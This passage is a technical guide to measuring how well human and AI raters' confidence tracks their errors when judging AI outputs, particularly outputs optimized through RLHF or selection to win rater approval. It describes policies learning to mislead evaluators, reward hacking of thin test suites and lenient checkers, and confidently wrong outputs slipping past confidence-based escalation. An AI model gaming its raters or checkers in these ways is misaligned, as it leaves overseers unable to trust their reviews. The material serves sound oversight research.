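# Measuring rater metacognition on policy-generated and adversarially selected items

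## What rater metacognition is, and why it is tested on optimized outputs

Rater metacognition is a rater's ability to tell which of their own verdicts are right. The rater, who may be a person or an AI judge, reads an AI system's output, decides whether it is correct, and says how sure they are. If they are surer when right than when wrong, the system's overseers can rely on the confident verdicts and recheck the rest. This is fairly easy to check on ordinary outputs, but a different test is needed to find out whether it still holds for outputs from a process built to win the rater's approval.

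In one hypothetical case, a rater has ten minutes to check a program, using a description of the problem and running the code on inputs of her choice. The program is hard to read, with nested loops and no helper functions, so she gives up on following the logic and writes four small tests. All four pass, so she accepts the program and says she is certain it is right. But it is wrong, and it fails many of the tests in the full suite, which she never sees. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) includes a program that got past its human evaluators in much this way, though the rater's certainty is added here for illustration.

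### Three questions about a rater

We can learn little about a rater from one verdict, because even a good rater is occasionally sure of a wrong one. An item is one question together with one output to rate. With verdicts on many items, we can ask three things about a rater, which people often confuse.

Discrimination is a rater's ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. A rater with good discrimination accepts most of the correct outputs and few of the wrong ones. Measuring it does not involve the rater's confidence.

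Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of being right. For example, a person or a language model that reports 75% confidence across many answers is well calibrated if three quarters of those answers are right (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*).

Metacognitive sensitivity is the degree to which a rater's confidence is higher on correct verdicts than on wrong ones. It depends on the order of the confidence ratings, not their level. One common score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one.

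A rater can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose three raters each see 100 outputs, of which 50 are correct.

| Rater | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Stated confidence | What the rater has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 60% on every verdict | Discrimination |
| Tom | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% on every verdict | Calibration |
| Ruth | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 90% when right, 80% when wrong | Metacognitive sensitivity |

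Ines gets 90 of 100 verdicts right but claims only 60, and her confidence is no guide to which ten are wrong. Tom tosses a coin and admits it. Ruth guesses too, but she uses two confidence levels that separate every right verdict from every wrong one. They average 85%, which is far too high for someone who is right half the time. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, use the same two levels for an imagined quiz-taker who gets 60% of the answers right. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give a more extreme example, in which someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one has perfect sensitivity but is wildly overconfident.

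Ruth is unusual among the three because her confidence is informative even though her verdicts are at chance. Fleming and Lau explain why, in theory, she should not exist. If her verdicts are pure guesses, the right ones are right by luck, and she has no information that distinguishes them from the wrong ones. She could exist if she learned something after giving her verdict. For example, she might have to guess under a deadline and then see the result of one more test before she states her confidence, with no chance to change the verdict. *Blind Insight* (Scott, Dienes and colleagues, 2014) uses its title as the name for informative confidence at chance accuracy. It contrasts this with blindsight, where people judge better than chance but their confidence does not separate right answers from wrong.

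Usually, though, a rater bases both the verdict and the confidence on the same evidence, so sensitivity tends to rise and fall with discrimination. A rater whose sensitivity drops may simply be facing harder items, so psychologists also measure sensitivity relative to discrimination.

Calibration is usually easier to fix than sensitivity. Li and Steyvers (2025) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that developers can often repair an AI system's calibration after the fact by fitting a curve from stated confidence to the observed rate of being right, whereas improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training. A rising curve changes the confidence levels but keeps their order, so it doesn't make confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If Ines's 60% is replaced with 90%, she is perfectly calibrated, but an overseer still cannot find her ten mistakes. If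 Ruth's 90% is replaced with 100% and her 80% with zero, the overseer can reverse every verdict she originally gave 80% and end up with no mistakes.

A shift in average confidence does not indicate a change in sensitivity. A rater can become more cautious on every item without getting better at spotting errors. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* treats average confidence as a nuisance variable because people can choose to use the top or the bottom of the scale.

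In what follows, "discrimination" always refers to the verdicts, not the confidence. Other work uses the word differently. Fleming and Lau list it as another name for metacognitive sensitivity, and Li and Steyvers report the same usage in forecasting research, where metacognitive sensitivity is also called "resolution".

### What overseers do with confidence

Overseers ask for confidence because nobody can check every output twice. Its simplest use is to decide which verdicts to accept without a second check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe a fact-checking system in which an AI judge rates each sentence first. They sample the judge 50 times per sentence, discard the samples with a faulty format, and take the majority verdict. The judge's confidence is the share of the remaining samples that agree with the majority. If it is above a chosen threshold,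 the verdict stands; otherwise, people rate the sentence.

Escalation follows the same logic but passes the item to a better or more expensive rater, such as a human expert or a stronger model. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) start with a cheap AI judge that compares two outputs, and pass the comparison to a stronger judge only when the cheap judge's confidence falls below a threshold. They fit the threshold on a small sample with known human preferences. They start from a very high value and lower it step by step for as long as an upper bound on the rate of disagreement with people stays under the user's limit. This guarantees, with high probability, a minimum rate of agreement with people on the comparisons the judges decide themselves.

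Confidence can also determine how much a label counts in training a model. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains a larger model on only the preference labels about which a small AI annotator was most confident. A softer method multiplies each label's term in the training loss by a weight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes such weights, but bases them on the annotators' consistency rather than their stated confidence. *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* (2017), however, argues that the best rule for combining crowd workers' answers doesn't use stated confidence, and that sorting confidence into categories adds noise to any estimate of the crowd's quality.

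All of these uses depend on sensitivity. Suppose a rater gives 1,000 verdicts, 200 of them wrong, and an expert has time to recheck the 300 with the lowest confidence. If confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, the expert finds all 200 mistakes. If the rater reports 80% confidence every time, the rater is perfectly calibrated, but the 300 are effectively a random draw, so the expert finds about 60 mistakes and misses the other 140. If the rater is more confident when wrong than when right, rechecking verdicts at random would catch more mistakes than rechecking those with the lowest confidence.

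Under an acceptance rule, the program that the rater confidently mislabeled passes with no second look. Under an escalation rule, the expert never sees it, because the expert reviews only the items the rater doubted. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) raises this problem for systems that use a model's confidence to decide which of its answers to send to people, since confidently wrong answers may never reach a person. Under a weighting rule, her mistaken label counts for more than another rater's hesitant correct one. A wrong verdict given with doubt takes up some expert time, but a confident one gets past every safeguard that relies on confidence, and if the label then enters training, it makes similar programs more likely.

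### Why the outputs are not a random sample

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a model on human labels. People rate outputs or choose the better of two, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Then they adjust the policy, which is the model that writes the outputs, so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. Wen and colleagues distinguish whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it as correct, and what score the reward model gives it as a stand-in for that person. Developers want correct outputs, but they can afford to collect only some human ratings, so they train mostly on the reward model's scores. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how companies repeat this process by asking users to choose between two responses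 and using their feedback to inform the reward model for the next round.

Training makes a kind of mistake rarer if raters catch it and score the output badly, but more common if they miss it and score the output well. The policy may well make fewer mistakes overall, but those that remain will tend to be the ones raters miss. This can happen even if the developer doesn't want to fool people and the policy has no aim of its own. Wen and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, in which human approval becomes a less accurate guide once training optimizes for it.

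The same pressure can break the link between a rater's confidence and her accuracy. For ordinary programs, four passed tests are decent evidence of correctness, since buggy code often fails even a simple test. A rater who has learned this can reasonably be nearly certain after four passes. But training can reward programs for passing simple tests. After a pilot in which raters relied heavily on their own tests, Wen and colleagues gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. Programs from a policy trained this way will tend to pass simple tests whether they are right or wrong, so the confidence a rater draws from those tests no longer tracks whether a program is correct.

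An item is optimized if somebody selected the output, wrote it, or trained the policy that produced it to win the approval of the rater or a stand-in for the rater. It is natural if the output came straight from a model without any such selection or training. A test on natural items measures how well a rater's confidence tracks their mistakes on outputs that nobody has optimized for approval. An overseer needs to know how well it tracks them on the outputs they actually receive, which have often been through several rounds of optimization.

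The gap affects even methods with proven guarantees. The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* assumes that the sample used to fit the threshold comes from the same population as the later cases. If the threshold is fit on natural items and then applied to the outputs of a policy that has since trained against the judge, the guarantee no longer covers those outputs.

A test on natural items doesn't measure which cues a rater relies on or how strongly training has optimized for them, so it can't show how much to discount the rater's score for optimized outputs. Applying a discount may still be good enough when optimization pressure is light. Sensitivity may not fall at all, since training can make outputs more correct as well as more convincing, and raters who have seen some polished nonsense may become warier of polish. Natural items remain necessary as a baseline, because without them a tester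 cannot tell whether optimization lowered sensitivity or it was already low.

Testers apply optimization pressure in three main ways. In best-of-n selection, they sample n outputs for each question and keep the one that a rater or a stand-in scores highest. They can also have a person or a model argue as convincingly as possible for an answer known to be false. The third way is to give raters outputs from checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at successive points in its training, and watch for a change. Wen and colleagues warn against assuming that findings about deliberately misleading outputs, such as persuasive wrong answers, carry over to outputs from ordinary training checkpoints, which reflect whatever was rewarded.

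All of these tests work with both people and AI judges. Testers can ask either kind of rater for a confidence figure. With an AI judge, they can also compute one from the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer, and Steyvers and Peters treat the stated and computed figures as separate kinds of confidence. Developers can train a policy directly against an AI judge, over as many outputs as they can pay for. People are too slow and expensive for that, so developers usually train against a stand-in for them, and an output that exploits a flaw in the stand-in will mislead a person only if the person shares the flaw.

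## Setting up the test: items, gold labels and confidence questions

To compare a rater's confidence on natural and optimized items, testers must first decide what counts as a correct output. They then give each item a gold label, which is the verdict they will treat as correct. They establish this label without the raters' help and hide it from them. If the label is wrong, testers will score a right verdict as a mistake or a mistake as a right verdict.

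### Choosing the gold labels

Mathematics problems with one final answer are the easiest to label, because a program can compare the output's answer with a stored one. These checkers rarely pass a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers. Rule-based checkers recognized 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example in which a checker rejected 0.028672 because the stored answer was the equivalent fraction, 448/15625. On 500 problems, the rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. According to *TinyV* (2025), most wrong rejections come from differences in language, formatting and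 notation, so it helps to prescribe an answer format and compare values instead of strings.

An AI judge is a poor substitute for such a checker. On the same 500 problems, one AI judge mislabeled about half the answers, wrongly rejecting 81 and wrongly accepting 168. If the rater under test is also an AI judge, both may wrongly accept the same outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the verdicts of nine leading AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

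For programs, testers can run a suite of tests that neither the policy nor the raters have seen. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), the model that writes the programs sees one test suite but not a second, hidden one. A program that passes both is labeled correct, one that passes only the visible suite is labeled defective, and one that fails the visible suite is excluded. Some wrong programs pass hidden tests too, so a "correct" label can be mistaken. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports 4 wrong programs among 216 that passed their tests, and a rate of 6.5% in a sample from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) found 589 buggy programs among submissions that the contest site AtCoder had accepted for 106 problems.

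For reading questions, people with unlimited time can determine the correct answer. Three to five such readers did this for each question in QuALITY, the set of questions on long passages that Wen and colleagues used. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The label is weak where the readers disagreed, so testers should drop those questions or analyze them separately.

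### What label error does to the results

Benchmarks commonly have a few wrong labels in every hundred. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. Errors also spread when one benchmark borrows from another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in later benchmarks built on it.

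Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, at random. A verdict looks like an error if it is right and the label is wrong, or if it is wrong and the label is right. If a is the share of verdicts that are truly right and e is the share of wrong labels, the labels are to blame for this share of the apparent errors:

ae / (ae + (1 − a)(1 − e))

| Verdicts that are truly right | Apparent errors that come from wrong labels |
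|---|---|
| 60% | 7% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 84% |

The share of apparent errors caused by wrong labels is highest where raters are most accurate, and raters with any metacognitive sensitivity are most accurate when they are confident. Suppose a rater gives 400 verdicts with full confidence, of which 392 are right and 8 wrong. If 5% of the labels are wrong, about 20 of the right verdicts will look like errors, as will 7 or 8 of the wrong ones. The testers will count about 27 confident errors, nearly three quarters of them due to the labels. The same problem affects tests of AI models' own answers. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) attributes more than half of apparent model failures to label noise on most of the benchmarks it examined, though real failures were hidden among them.

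Label error can also distort the comparison between natural and optimized items. Suppose that on both kinds of item, raters have an 80% chance of being more confident in a right verdict than in a wrong one, but they are right on 90% of natural items and 60% of optimized ones. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, some right verdicts are counted as errors. These make up a larger share of the apparent errors on natural items, where raters make few real errors. The measured chance is then about 70% on natural items and 77% on optimized ones, so sensitivity appears to rise when it hasn't changed, and a real fall of a few points would not show.

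### How optimized outputs exploit weak labels

Errors in the gold labels may coincide with the raters' own errors. Suppose the gold label for a program depends on three simple tests, and training has rewarded programs for passing simple tests. A wrong program may then pass both the rater's own tests and the gold tests. If the rater accepts it with full confidence, the testers record a confident correct verdict. If a more careful rater finds the bug and confidently rejects the program, they record a confident mistake. The rater who missed the bug then gets the better score, even though the test is meant to detect that failure.

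Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how much a small test suite misses. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about 3 tests per task, and an extension adds about 105 more. Zhang trained copies of a small model on the same tasks, rewarding some for passing the original tests and others for passing the extra ones. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, with no matching gain on new tasks. Zhang then audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and confirmed that about 48% were wrong, so failing a large automatic suite does not prove that a program is wrong.

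The share of these programs did not grow over 400 training steps, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes, so the policy did not learn to exploit the thin tests more in this experiment. Other flaws are easier to learn to exploit. In a controlled arithmetic experiment by Gupta and Joshi, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". A model trained against this checker had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training with a correct checker. They also report that an AI checker without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

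A label error rate measured on natural items may not hold for optimized ones. The gold label should be based on tests that were not used in training or selection, and experts who don't know the raters' verdicts should recheck a random sample of labels at every level of optimization pressure. If they recheck only the items where a rater confidently disagreed with the gold label, any correction will favor the raters.

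A program that passed its tests can be rechecked by looking for another test that it fails. *TestJack* (2026) counts such a test against the program only if the reference solution passes it and the test checks something the task asked for. Without the second condition, a program could fail just because it differs from the reference in a way the task leaves open.

### Time, source text and tools

Raters should have the same time, sources and tools as the reviewers they stand in for, because any rater will fail if testers withhold the evidence. A rater who judges a summary without seeing the article can go only by how plausible it sounds. If she accepts a polished but false summary, that doesn't show how reviewers with the article would do.

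Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge a program, for which they could write and run tests. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which take about a quarter of an hour to read, so in three minutes raters could only search for the relevant parts. The three-minute limit is a reasonable model of a hurried crowd worker, but not of an expert who can spend a morning on one answer. It is generous compared with the time anonymous users spend on feedback, which Wen and colleagues point out may be about a minute.

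A test can be unrealistic if raters have more or less help than the real reviewers. Wen and colleagues disabled copying in the programming task so that raters could not paste the code into ChatGPT. This suits a test of how well people do unaided, but if the real reviewers work with an AI assistant, the raters should have one too.

Limiting how much an AI judge may reason before its verdict is the counterpart of giving a human rater a time limit. Testers should fix this limit, along with the model version, the prompt, and any access to search or code execution. They should also prefer new questions to published ones, since the judge may have seen the gold labels for published questions in its training data.

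A pilot on natural items will show whether the task is usable. If raters are close to chance, their accuracy has little room to fall, and if they are nearly always right, there are too few errors to study. The remedy is to choose easier or harder questions without changing the raters' access, because the oversight being modeled determines it.

### The mix of correct and wrong outputs

The share of a policy's outputs that are correct may rise or fall during training. If the share among the test items changes with it, the results will shift even if the raters judge exactly as before. Take a rater who accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and who always reports 75% confidence when she accepts. If half of the outputs are correct, 75% of her acceptances are right, and she looks perfectly calibrated. If 80% are correct, 92% of her acceptances are right, and she looks underconfident.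 If only 20% are correct, 43% of her acceptances are right, and she looks badly overconfident.

The simplest solution is to keep the mix of correct and wrong outputs the same at every level of pressure, for example half and half. An even split also gives the most information about both kinds of output for a given number of items.

Testers can reweight the results to estimate how raters would do on the policy's natural mix of correct and wrong outputs, as Wen and colleagues did after balancing most of their sample. Suppose the test contains 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs, but 80% of the policy's outputs are correct. Each correct output gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each wrong one a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A rater who is right on 90 of the correct outputs and 70 of the wrong ones scores 80% before reweighting and 86% after.

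Reweighting assumes that raters would judge each output the same way under a different mix. They may not, because raters who rarely see wrong outputs have reason to become more accepting. Instructions about errors can also affect judgments. When Servajean and Servajean warned AI models in the prompt that one of two answers carried a high risk, the models usually became more reluctant to give that answer. Instructions about the mix or the consequences of mistakes should therefore be identical at every level of pressure.

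### Asking for confidence

Raters can give their verdict and their confidence on a single scale from "certainly wrong" to "certainly correct". Wen and colleagues used five points, from 0% to 100% confidence that the output is correct, and counted anything above 50% as acceptance. Confidence in the verdict grows with distance from the midpoint, so a rater who chooses 25% has rejected the output with 75% confidence. A single scale is quick to use and keeps the verdict and confidence consistent.

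The midpoint of the scale is hard to score because a rater who chooses it hasn't judged the output either correct or incorrect. Wen and colleagues counted it as a rejection, so an "unsure" rating is scored as right whenever the output is wrong, and as wrong otherwise. Under this rule, a rater who moves from "unsure" to "probably correct" on a wrong output goes from right to wrong, though she never knew the answer. A scale with an even number of points avoids the problem by making raters lean towards correct or incorrect.

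The alternative is to ask for a verdict and then a confidence rating, as Servajean and Servajean did with AI models on a scale from 1 to 5. This suits the measures that compare verdicts with confidence, and it forces the rater to choose. It also lets raters doubt a verdict they have just given. On one task, two of the three models were right less than half the time when they gave the lowest rating, so reversing those verdicts would have made them more accurate. Testers need to say whether the lowest rating means "a guess" or "probably mistaken", and should ask for the rating before the rater learns anything more about the item.

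A confidence scale with more points does not necessarily give more information. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six AI models to answer quiz questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most-used numbers accounted for 78% to 92% of its ratings. A 0–20 scale gave better metacognitive sensitivity relative to discrimination than 0–100 for every model, and a 0–5 scale did worst. The models were rating their own answers rather than someone else's. Dai and Wang also split the ratings into high and low at 90% or 95% of the scale, so part of the difference may come from where the split falls. On a 0–5 scale, only a rating of 5 counts as high. Still, a tester who changed the scale halfway through a study could mistake the effect of the new scale for a change in the rater.

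### Paying people for honest confidence

Raters who earn a bonus for being right may also need a reason to report their confidence honestly. A proper scoring rule gives them the highest expected payment when they report what they believe. Under the quadratic score, a common proper scoring rule, a rater who states confidence c (as a fraction) in a verdict might earn 10 × (1 − (1 − c)²) dollars if the verdict is right and 10 × (1 − c²) dollars if it is wrong.

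Consider a rater who believes that her verdict has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Payment if right | Payment if wrong | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 60% | $8.40 | $6.40 | $7.80 |
| 70% | $9.10 | $5.10 | $7.90 |
| 80% | $9.60 | $3.60 | $7.80 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $7.00 |

She does best by stating 70%. In general, if she believes her verdict has probability p of being correct, stating c instead lowers her expected payment by 10 × (c − p)² dollars, so she loses money on average by overstating or understating her confidence. The scale should start at 50%. Otherwise she could give the verdict she thinks less likely, state 30% confidence, and expect the same $7.90.

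Suppose the testers want to discourage "unsure" answers. They pay $5 for a right verdict given with certainty and nothing for a wrong one. A verdict given with 75% confidence earns $3 if right and $1 if wrong, and "unsure" always earns $1. A rater with no idea of the answer can expect $2.50 from claiming certainty, $2 from claiming 75%, and $1 from answering "unsure". A rater who is 90% sure also does best by claiming certainty. If all raters maximize their expected pay, they all claim certainty, and their reported confidence carries no information. Wen and colleagues, whose bonus also discouraged "unsure", warn readers not to treat the reported confidence as true probabilities.

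Even a proper rule assumes that raters care only about their average earnings. A rater who dislikes risk will shade her report toward 50%, where the payment is the same whether she is right or wrong. Many raters also will not work out the best strategy from a formula, so testers should show them the table and say plainly that honest reports pay best. If the real reviewers get a fair hourly wage with no confidence bonus, paying the raters the same way may be better.

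### Getting confidence from AI judges

An AI judge's confidence can mean the number it states, the probability it gave to the token expressing its verdict, or the share of repeated runs that agree. These measures can differ for the same item, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that every evaluation state which one it tested.

Token probabilities used to be the usual recommendation. Steyvers and Peters report that earlier studies consistently found them better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. They also vary continuously, but *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) cautions that they partly measure how fluent an answer is.

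More recent results are mixed. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) tested an AI judge that had to write out its analysis before giving its verdict in a fixed data format. At least 99% of its token probabilities were above 0.999, perhaps because the analysis had already settled the verdict. The probabilities were nearly useless for telling right verdicts from wrong ones on two public benchmarks and misleading on a third, where a right verdict had only a 37% chance of having a higher probability than a wrong one. Yet on checks from the researchers' own company, token probabilities did better than stated confidence in three of the four cases with both measures. Agreement across five sampled lines of reasoning did moderately well on the two benchmarks where the researchers tried it, scoring 65% and 58% on the same measure, but it took five times the computation.

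Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that stated confidence has improved with newer models. In the prompt, Hsiao warned the judge that it had been overconfident in the past, then told it to argue for "true", argue for "false" and decide. On the newer GPT models, the resulting confidence matched human ratings of summaries more consistently across subjective and less subjective questions than a score based on token probabilities did. Hsiao deliberately left out tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, so the finding may not apply to them.

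Availability may determine whether a study uses token probabilities or stated confidence. Claude models have never returned token probabilities, according to Hsiao, and Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.1 Pro. Qi and colleagues add that OpenAI's reasoning models don't return them when reasoning is on. A study that compares several commercial judges, or compares judges with people, will usually have to rely on stated confidence.

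The order of the parts of the answer also matters. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) has the model give its choice, then a confidence score from 0 to 100, then an explanation. A model writes in order, so the explanation comes too late to inform the score unless the model reasoned before answering. Hsiao's prompt puts the arguments first.

Repeated sampling takes the most compute, and it measures only how much a judge's verdict varies by chance. If an optimized output reliably triggers the same mistake, all five samples will agree, and confidence will be at its maximum even though the verdict is wrong. Five samples also allow only three levels of majority (three, four or five out of five). The best primary measure is the one overseers use to accept or escalate verdicts, and testers should choose it before they see the results. Collecting the other measures too, where they are available,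 will show whether optimization has made one kind of confidence unreliable or all of them.

### Assigning items and screening raters

Each rater should see each question only once, because they may remember the passage or the bug the second time. Testers can still compare levels of pressure on the same questions by rotating the levels across groups of raters. With 200 questions and four levels, they divide the questions into four sets of 50 and the raters into four groups. The first group sees set A at the lowest level, set B at the second, and so on. Each later group starts set A one level higher than the previous group did, and returns to the lowest level after reaching the highest. Every rater then judges 50 outputs at each level without repeating a question, and every question appears at all four levels. An AI judge that starts a new conversation for each item can't remember earlier items,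 so it can rate every question at every level.

Raters should not know which policy produced an output or how strongly it was optimized, and Wen and colleagues withheld this information. Outputs from different optimization levels should come in random order so that tiredness or practice doesn't affect some levels more than others. Blinding can't be perfect, because optimized outputs may be longer or better organized and a rater may notice. But testers should not remove these differences, since they may be what misleads people.

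Raters should also get no feedback during the test. Feedback can change how people set their confidence, as Steyvers and Peters note, and it may make them warier of polished responses. A bonus paid after each item reveals whether the verdict was right, so testers should pay the total at the end. But if the real reviewers receive regular feedback, the test should supply it in the same form and at the same rate.

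Testers often screen raters before the main test. Wen and colleagues had each candidate judge ten outputs, then kept 35 of 45 for the reading task and 10 of 20 for programming. Some of those they removed had cheated, for example by submitting ChatGPT-style answers, or had written tests in the wrong format. Others were very inaccurate or agreed blindly with the model's arguments.

Removing cheats protects the data, but if inaccurate raters are also removed, the result describes a different population. Optimized outputs may be most misleading to people who agree with whatever an argument claims, so a test that excludes them may understate the problem for an unscreened workforce. The result still applies to a company that screens its reviewers the same way. Ten items are also too few for a strict cutoff. If candidates need eight right out of ten, someone with a long-run accuracy of 70% will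 fail about six times in ten, and someone with a long-run accuracy of 60% will pass about one time in six.

The screening items must not count toward the results, because some people pass by luck. If their lucky verdicts on natural items form the baseline, their accuracy will seem to fall on the optimized items even if optimization had no effect. The same problem arises when a tester tries twenty AI judges on a set of natural items and keeps the best one. That judge's score is partly luck, so the tester must retest it on fresh natural items before comparing its scores on natural and optimized items.

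## Computing discrimination, calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

This section uses one invented data set to show how each measure works and where it fails. A rater judges 200 natural items and 200 optimized ones. Each set contains 100 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones. She uses a five-point scale to rate how likely each output is to be correct, and any rating above 50% counts as acceptance.

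| Rating | Correct outputs (same in both sets) | Wrong natural outputs | Wrong optimized outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 8 | 30 |
| 75% | 30 | 17 | 25 |
| 50% | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 25% | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| 0% | 8 | 30 | 12 |

Because she rates the correct outputs identically in both sets, every difference below comes from the wrong outputs.

### Verdicts

The hit rate, the share of correct outputs she accepts, is (40 + 30)/100 = 70% in both sets. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs she accepts, is (8 + 17)/100 = 25% on natural items and (30 + 25)/100 = 55% on optimized ones. Her accuracy falls from (70 + 75)/200 = 72.5% on natural items to (70 + 45)/200 = 57.5% on optimized ones.

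Accuracy doesn't separate a rater's ability from her leniency. Signal detection theory does this with a simple model, in which each output leaves the rater with an impression of its quality. The impressions of correct outputs and of wrong outputs each follow a normal distribution, with the same spread. The rater accepts an output when the impression exceeds her criterion. Discrimination, or d′, is the distance between the centers of the two distributions in standard deviations:

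d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it. For natural items, d′ = 0.524 − (−0.674), or about 1.20. For optimized items, d′ = 0.524 − 0.126, or about 0.40. If either rate is exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half an acceptance and half a rejection to the counts for both correct and wrong outputs before computing the rates.

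The usual formula for the criterion is c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)). Here c falls from 0.075 to −0.325, even though the rater accepts the same share of correct outputs as before. It falls because c measures the criterion from the midpoint between the two distributions, and that midpoint moved when the wrong outputs became more convincing. A tester who sees c fall should therefore check the hit rate before concluding that the rater has become more lenient.

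### Confidence in the verdicts

Testers first convert each rating into confidence in the verdict, so that ratings of 0%, 25% and 50% become rejections with 100%, 75% and 50% confidence. On natural items, for example, the rater gives the right verdict with full confidence on the 40 correct outputs rated 100% and the 30 wrong outputs rated 0%.

| Confidence in the verdict | Natural: right | Natural: wrong | Optimized: right | Optimized: wrong |
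|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 16 | 52 | 38 |
| 75% | 60 | 29 | 48 | 37 |
| 50% | 15 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 145 | 55 | 115 | 85 |

Her mean confidence is (86 × 100 + 89 × 75 + 25 × 50)/200 = 82.6% on natural items and (90 × 100 + 85 × 75 + 25 × 50)/200 = 83.1% on optimized ones. The mean barely changes because many wrong outputs went from confident rejection to confident acceptance, so an overseer who monitored only average confidence would miss this shift.

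However, the error rate among her fully certain verdicts rises from 19% (16 of 86) to 42% (38 of 90). An overseer who trusted every fully certain verdict would face this error rate, which depends on the mix of correct and wrong outputs. If 80% of the policy's outputs were correct, reweighting would give 17% and 26%.

### Type-2 AUROC

The type-2 AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn right verdict carries more confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. On natural items there are 145 × 55 = 7,975 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The right verdict has more confidence in 70 × 39 + 60 × 10 = 3,330 of them. The two tie in 70 × 16 + 60 × 29 + 15 × 10 = 3,010. The score is therefore:

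(3,330 + ½ × 3,010) / 7,975 ≈ 0.61

The same calculation for optimized items gives (2,924 + ½ × 3,902)/9,775, or about 0.50. Her confidence therefore does not help distinguish her correct judgments from her incorrect ones on optimized items, although it helped somewhat on natural items.

The name refers to another way of computing the same number, which Fleming and Lau describe. Each confidence level serves in turn as the cutoff for "high confidence". Each cutoff gives one point on a graph of the share of right verdicts with high confidence against the share of wrong verdicts with high confidence. On natural items, these shares are 70/145 = 48% and 16/55 = 29% at a cutoff of 100%, and 90% and 82% at a cutoff of 75%. The area under the straight lines that join these points, from the bottom left corner of the graph to the top right, is 0.61.

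Testers can easily compute the wrong area with a standard software function. If they enter the raw ratings and the gold labels, they get the ordinary AUROC, which is about 0.77 on natural items and 0.58 on optimized ones. This is the chance that a correct output gets a higher rating than a wrong one, so it measures discrimination. To get the type-2 AUROC, they must enter the rater's confidence in each verdict and whether that verdict was right. Li and Steyvers warn against confusing the two measures.

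Computing the type-2 AUROC for acceptances alone is also useful, because accepted outputs are the ones that reach users or enter training. On natural items, she accepts 70 correct outputs, 40 with certainty, and 25 wrong ones, 8 with certainty. The score is (40 × 17 + ½ × (40 × 8 + 30 × 17))/(70 × 25), or about 0.63. On optimized items, it is (40 × 25 + ½ × (40 × 30 + 30 × 25))/(70 × 55), or about 0.51. For rejections alone, the score falls from 0.59 on natural items to 0.50 on optimized ones.

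Splitting the verdicts this way also guards against a misleading result. Many raters may be more confident when they accept than when they reject. If so, optimization can lower the overall score because it turns right rejections into wrong acceptances, even if confidence within each kind of verdict is as informative as before. In the invented data, the score falls within both kinds of verdict, so this shift in verdicts doesn't explain the drop.

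### Calibration and the Brier score

A calibration curve plots the share of correct verdicts at each level of confidence. A perfectly calibrated rater's points lie on the diagonal, where that share equals the confidence level.

| Confidence | Right on natural items | Right on optimized items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 67% | 56% |
| 100% | 81% | 58% |

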